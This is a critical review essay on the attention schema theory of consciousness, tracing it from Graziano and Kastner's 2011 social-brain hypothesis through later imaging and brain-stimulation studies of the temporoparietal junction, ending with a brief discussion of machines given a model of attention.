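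Marco Iacoboni, who studies mirror neurons, agreed that people probably need more than simulation, but he questioned the anatomy. The STS has a well-defined location and a clear role in perceiving the movement of living things. But researchers have associated the TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex with many different tasks, and the prefrontal region often counts as active in social tasks only because its activity falls less than in the control task. Graziano and Kastner conceded that, of these regions, only the STS had an experimental link to mirror neurons, and they called the rest of their scheme speculation.

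Simulation theory also predicts that some of the same brain areas will respond to oneself and to others, so shared activity would not by itself show that the brain is modelling attention. Neither side discussed this further problem.

The evidence from mirror-touch synaesthesia is ambiguous in the same way. People with this condition feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. Michael Banissy and colleagues suggested that the brains of people with the condition assign another person's tactile awareness to the wrong body. However, the only region known to respond differently in these people was the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, which Graziano and Kastner had not discussed. They replied that the condition supports their general approach but not necessarily their specific theory.

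Smallwood pointed to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that stay active when people have no task to do and contribute to daydreaming. Many of the same regions are active when people think about others, as one might expect if private thought used the brain's social systems. Graziano and Kastner welcomed the suggestion. But Smallwood also warned that many other networks are active at rest, and that probably not all of them contribute directly to conscious thought. Smallwood added that daydreams may become conscious only when their contents spread widely through the brain, as global workspace theory holds.

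The weakest support comes from *Near-death experiences as a tool for forming a broader comprehension* (Agrillo and Agrillo, 2012). People who come close to death sometimes report meeting dead relatives or human figures they don't recognise. Agrillo and Agrillo argued that if people simply saw whomever they hoped to see, many should meet their dead pets, but only two people in almost 300 cases did. They took this as a sign that consciousness and social perception share a system. At most, the finding suggests that social machinery shapes what people see in these visions, not that it makes them aware of what they see.

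## How did the hypothesis become the attention schema theory, and how has it fared?

In their 2011 reply to the commentators, Graziano and Kastner already described awareness as "a schema", by analogy with the body schema, the brain's running model of where the limbs are and how they move. Graziano adapted the article in his 2013 book *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, and by 2014 he and his Princeton colleagues were calling the proposal the attention schema theory. They kept the central claim that awareness is a simplified model of attention but changed their account of the model's main purpose, so the theory depends much less on social ability than the original hypothesis did.

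### Controlling one's own attention

In the 2011 example, Abel models Bill's attention to guess what Bill will do next. Graziano and Webb (2014), in *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness*, started instead from the problem of controlling one's own attention. Engineers have found that a complicated system is easier to control with a model of it, even a crude one. A general can keep track of an army by moving plastic soldiers around a map. The body schema is also crude, with no information about bones or muscle proteins, but people move badly when it fails. Graziano and Webb reasoned that a brain that controls its own attention should have a similar model of attention.

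In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), Graziano proposed an order in which these abilities evolved. The hydra, a simple water animal, has a net of nerves but apparently no way to strengthen one signal at the expense of others. Crabs, flies and birds can all do this, so the ability probably appeared about half a billion years ago. Birds and mammals can also direct attention according to their goals, and their last common ancestor lived about 350 million years ago. Graziano suggested that a model of attention evolved along with this control, and that animals later began to use it to model each other's attention. That may have happened with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, or much earlier.

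These dates are guesses based on comparisons of living animals, which provide more evidence about attention than about any model of it. But the proposed order is a change from 2011, when Graziano and Kastner presumed that the abilities to model oneself and others evolved together. This change also makes the theory less vulnerable, because evidence that the brain uses separate systems to model its own attention and other people's would now refute only an extension of the theory.

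In exchange, the theory gained a clearer prediction about behaviour. When people attend to something without being aware of it, they should control that attention poorly. *The attention schema theory* compares this to moving an arm that is numb and hidden from view. The arm still works, but it is hard to move accurately or hold still, and people sometimes use too much force.

### Explaining why people claim to have experience

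The later papers keep the argument from report and describe the model's contents in more detail. In Graziano and Webb's example, a monkey attends to a banana. Its brain models the banana, the monkey and the relation between them, which is attention. As in the 2011 account, the model of attention leaves out the neurons. The monkey's higher cognition can draw only on these models, so the monkey concludes that it has an experience of the banana.

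In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) was explicit that the theory explains why a brain claims to have a nonphysical experience, not how a brain produces one. He was sympathetic to philosophers who call consciousness an illusion but preferred the word "caricature", because most people think of an illusion as a fault with nothing real behind it, whereas he regards the model as useful and the attention it represents as real. Calling consciousness an illusion also raises the question of who is experiencing the illusion.

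Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, divided consciousness in two. They used "i-consciousness" for information that has won the competition for attention and become available throughout the brain, and "m-consciousness" for the mysterious extra essence that people believe accompanies this information. They think global workspace theory explains i-consciousness. They argued that m-consciousness does not exist as such and is only the brain's rough model of i-consciousness. They compared it to the old belief that a force streams out of the eyes, which scientists have abandoned, and argued that scientists should abandon the idea of an extra essence too.

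This position is clearer than Graziano and Kastner's 2011 view that experience exists and is information. But the comparison with eye beams is weak. Scientists rejected the beams after looking for their effects and finding none, and Graziano and colleagues concede that experience may be impossible to test in this way. Belief in eye beams shows that intuitions about minds can be badly wrong, which is a reason for caution about our intuition about experience but does not refute it. Graziano and colleagues also define m-consciousness as nonphysical, so anyone who thinks that experience is real and physical can agree that m-consciousness does not exist.

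### Kevin and the faint dot

In their 2011 reply, Graziano and Kastner proposed two experiments. One was to find the brain areas that model other people's attention and test whether disrupting them impairs a person's own awareness. The other was to test whether a patient with neglect misjudges other people's attention to the patient's neglected side. Nobody seems to have run the second experiment, which would need a careful design because a patient who fails to notice a cup on the left can hardly judge whether someone else is looking at it.

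Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014), in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, carried out the first. Fifty volunteers, each lying in a scanner, saw an object, such as a cupcake or a burning house, followed by a cartoon face called Kevin. Kevin looked towards the object's position or away from it, and his expression either suited the object or did not. The volunteers rated how aware of the object he seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. They usually chose the top rating if both cues suggested awareness and the bottom rating if both suggested a lack of it. If the cues conflicted, they most often chose the middle.

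Kelly and colleagues reasoned that a system for working out Kevin's awareness would have to do more processing when the cues conflicted. They therefore compared trials in which the volunteers had compromised between conflicting cues with trials in which the cues agreed. The TPJ on both sides of the brain was more active in the conflict trials, as were several areas of the frontal lobes.

One to eight weeks later, 18 of the volunteers returned for magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of brain about a centimetre across. They pressed a key whenever they saw a tiny dot, which appeared on the left or right for a fifth of a second. The dot was so faint that they missed it about half the time. Each trial included one pulse over the left or right TPJ. For 13 people, the researchers aimed at the spot that had responded most strongly in that person's scan. A pulse there impaired detection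 on the opposite side of the visual field, and the interaction between visual field and stimulated side was significant (F = 5.76, P = 0.03). For 14 people, they aimed 2 centimetres further forward, at a part of the TPJ that had not responded to Kevin, and found no significant interaction (F = 0.11, P = 0.75).

This is better evidence than anything in the 2011 article, because the researchers used a social task to choose the spot and then changed what people could see. The claim that the spot matters is less secure, because Kelly and colleagues analysed the two sites separately and did not test whether the effects differed. One result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance, particularly in groups this small. At least nine people must have contributed data at both sites, so a direct comparison was possible.

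The dot task also does not separate awareness from attention. People would miss faint dots on one side if the pulse disrupted their model of attention, but also if it weakened attention itself or the visual signal. Kelly and colleagues concluded only that the two kinds of attribution may share "at least some partial overlap" in brain mechanisms, which is considerably weaker than the 2011 claim that the same machinery does both.

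### What else the region does

Another problem is that the TPJ might have been responding to any hard decision in the scans of people judging Kevin. Volunteers took longer to respond in the conflict trials, about 1.7 seconds compared with 1.4. Kelly and colleagues found no comparable activity when only Kevin's gaze or only his expression conflicted with the object. This suggests that the region responds to the combination of cues, but it does not show that it is specific to awareness.

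Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, used a statistical method that separates overlapping signals to examine the region during five tasks. For one task, they reanalysed scans from 20 of the people who had judged Kevin. For the others, other volunteers read about false beliefs, recognised words they had seen earlier, responded to targets after misleading arrows, or counted rare rows of Xs among rows of Os. The upper part of the right TPJ was active in all five tasks. The false-belief task also activated a separate area further back, and the misleading-arrow task activated one further forward.

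Judging Kevin's awareness activated only the upper, general-purpose part. That area also responded when people recognised a word, which weakens the case that it is specialised for attributing awareness. But the volunteers were not the same in every task, and the method could not compare exact locations, so slightly different patches of cortex may have responded in the two tasks.

The review *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control* considers another explanation of the TPJ, that the region updates the brain's picture of a situation when something unexpected happens. Igelström and colleagues point out that this would account for its response to misleading arrows, rare targets and conflicting social cues. Kevin's gaze and expression are cues of this last kind. Updating a model of attention could be one example of this broader function, but activity during the Kevin task cannot show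 that the brain is modelling attention in particular.

### Taking awareness away

A more direct way to study a person's own awareness is to change it while leaving attention alone. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano defended a 2016 experiment that he ran with Webb and others to try to do this. They followed a picture with a second image that could hide it, and changing the timing by 50 milliseconds determined whether volunteers reported seeing the picture. The picture drew a similar amount of attention either way, but brain networks that run through the TPJ were more active when people were aware of it.

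Jorge Morales and colleagues objected that the researchers had measured attention at only one moment, 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Attention might have differed at other times, and an earlier experiment by the same group showed that it did. Graziano replied that attention fluctuated more without awareness but was about the same on average over 590 milliseconds. The volunteers' brain activity was also unrelated to how much their attention differed between the two conditions. Graziano also answered the charge that he was treating attention and awareness as both linked and separable. He said that the motor cortex controls the arm but is a different thing from the arm.

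The answer about the arm is fair, but the measurement problem remains. A brain region might respond to the fluctuations rather than the average. If awareness helps to control attention, as the theory says, no experiment can remove awareness and leave attention unchanged.

Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues (2021) used that link to test the theory in *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction*. They wrote that the theory would be false if people lost awareness of something but could still control their attention to it normally. In their experiment, a ring flashed on a screen and a slanted line appeared beside it half a second later. For each volunteer, the line appeared on the same side in 85 per cent of trials, though nobody was told this. When the ring was red and easy to see, volunteers reported the slant about 13 milliseconds faster if the line was on its usual side.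 The 18 people in this analysis had learned where to move their attention without noticing the pattern. Another 17 people were shown a black ring, but the black rings that followed hid it from awareness. For them the advantage was less than a millisecond.

The theory predicts this result and is also consistent with earlier behavioural experiments. When people were unaware of an item, they could not keep their attention on it in one experiment, where it was relevant, or suppress attention to it in another, where it was irrelevant. The second finding matters because a simple shortage of attention would explain only the first. However, the hidden ring may have produced a weaker signal in the visual system as well as escaping awareness. Earlier tests showed that the ring still attracted attention, but a signal strong enough to do that might be too weak for the brain to learn from.

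The scans provide weaker evidence than the reaction times. With the red ring, the right TPJ was more active when the line appeared on the unusual side, and with the black ring the researchers detected no such difference. But people who have not learned where to expect the line cannot be surprised by its position, so any region that responds to broken expectations would show the same pattern, whether or not it models attention.

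### One's own attention and other people's

None of these experiments compared how the brain represents a person's own attention with how it represents someone else's. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*. Thirty-two people read short stories in a brain scanner. The main character, a named person or "you", either looked for an object, such as a red tie in a closet, or had their attention caught by it. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from patterns of brain activity which kind of attention a story described.

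The program was right 52.9 per cent of the time using data from the left TPJ, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The result for the right TPJ, the side that Graziano and Kastner had stressed in 2011, was 51.4 per cent and not statistically significant. Guterstam and colleagues suggested that volunteers who thought they were taking a reading test may have relied more on language, which could have favoured the left side.

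The researchers had predicted that some social areas would represent the two kinds of attention differently for oneself and for others, but found no sign of this. They then tested the opposite idea, that the patterns of activity are the same for both. A program trained on stories about "you" and tested on stories about other people, or vice versa, identified the kind of attention correctly 51.9 per cent of the time in the left TPJ (P = 0.04). This fits the 2011 hypothesis, but the effect is tiny and the test was not planned. Both sets of stories also used the same kinds of phrases, such as "looking for" and "attention is captured by", so the program may have picked up the meaning of the words. In addition, the participants were reading that "you" notice a tie, which is rather different from noticing one.

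In *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others* (2025), Christian, Nastase and colleagues studied real lapses of attention. Twenty-eight people concentrated on their breathing and pressed a button when they realised their mind had wandered. They also watched videos of a man doing the same exercise and pressed when they thought his mind had wandered. For comparison, they counted their own breaths or the man's and pressed at every fifth one. In the three seconds before a press, some brain areas were more active when people monitored attention than when they counted breaths. These areas overlapped for self and other, and the overlap included the right TPJ and parts of the frontal lobes.

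This comparison was missing in 2011, and the hypothesis predicts the overlap. However, by the published coordinates, the two peaks in the right TPJ were about 8 millimetres apart, with the peak for one's own attention higher. Scholz and colleagues had found a similar gap, in the same direction, between shifting one's own attention and thinking about another person's beliefs. Christian and colleagues said the difference could be noise, or could mean that models of oneself and of others rely on different parts of the region.

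Unlike counting, both monitoring tasks also involve an uncertain judgement that somebody has gone off course, which could produce overlapping activity without a shared model of attention. People are also aware of breathing during both the monitoring and the counting, the same weakness that led Graziano and Kastner to discount scans of self-reflection in 2011. Christian and colleagues' volunteers made deliberate judgements about attention, and the researchers call the model of attention "metacognitive", a description that Graziano and Kastner had resisted.

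They also suggested that shared machinery gives people a built-in bias towards empathy, because a system that has learned to benefit oneself would tend to seek the same benefits for others. The experiment did not measure empathy, and a good model of someone's attention can also help a person exploit them, as when a pickpocket tracks what the victim is attending to.

### Machines with an attention schema

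Graziano and Webb thought engineers could give a machine attention, a simplified model of that attention, and a general processor that could consult the model and talk about it. They thought such a machine would be convinced that it was aware, and in 2014 they guessed that a well-funded effort could build one within perhaps a decade. Graziano later imagined a system that predicts what a man will do in a room with a doughnut, a puddle and a phone. Even with full information about his goals and possible actions, the system must still track what he is attending to, because he may step in a puddle he hasn't noticed. This is a good reason to give a machine a model of human attention, whether or not the theory of consciousness is right. A machine's report that it is aware would be poor evidence for the theory, since engineers could make a machine produce the same words without a model of attention.
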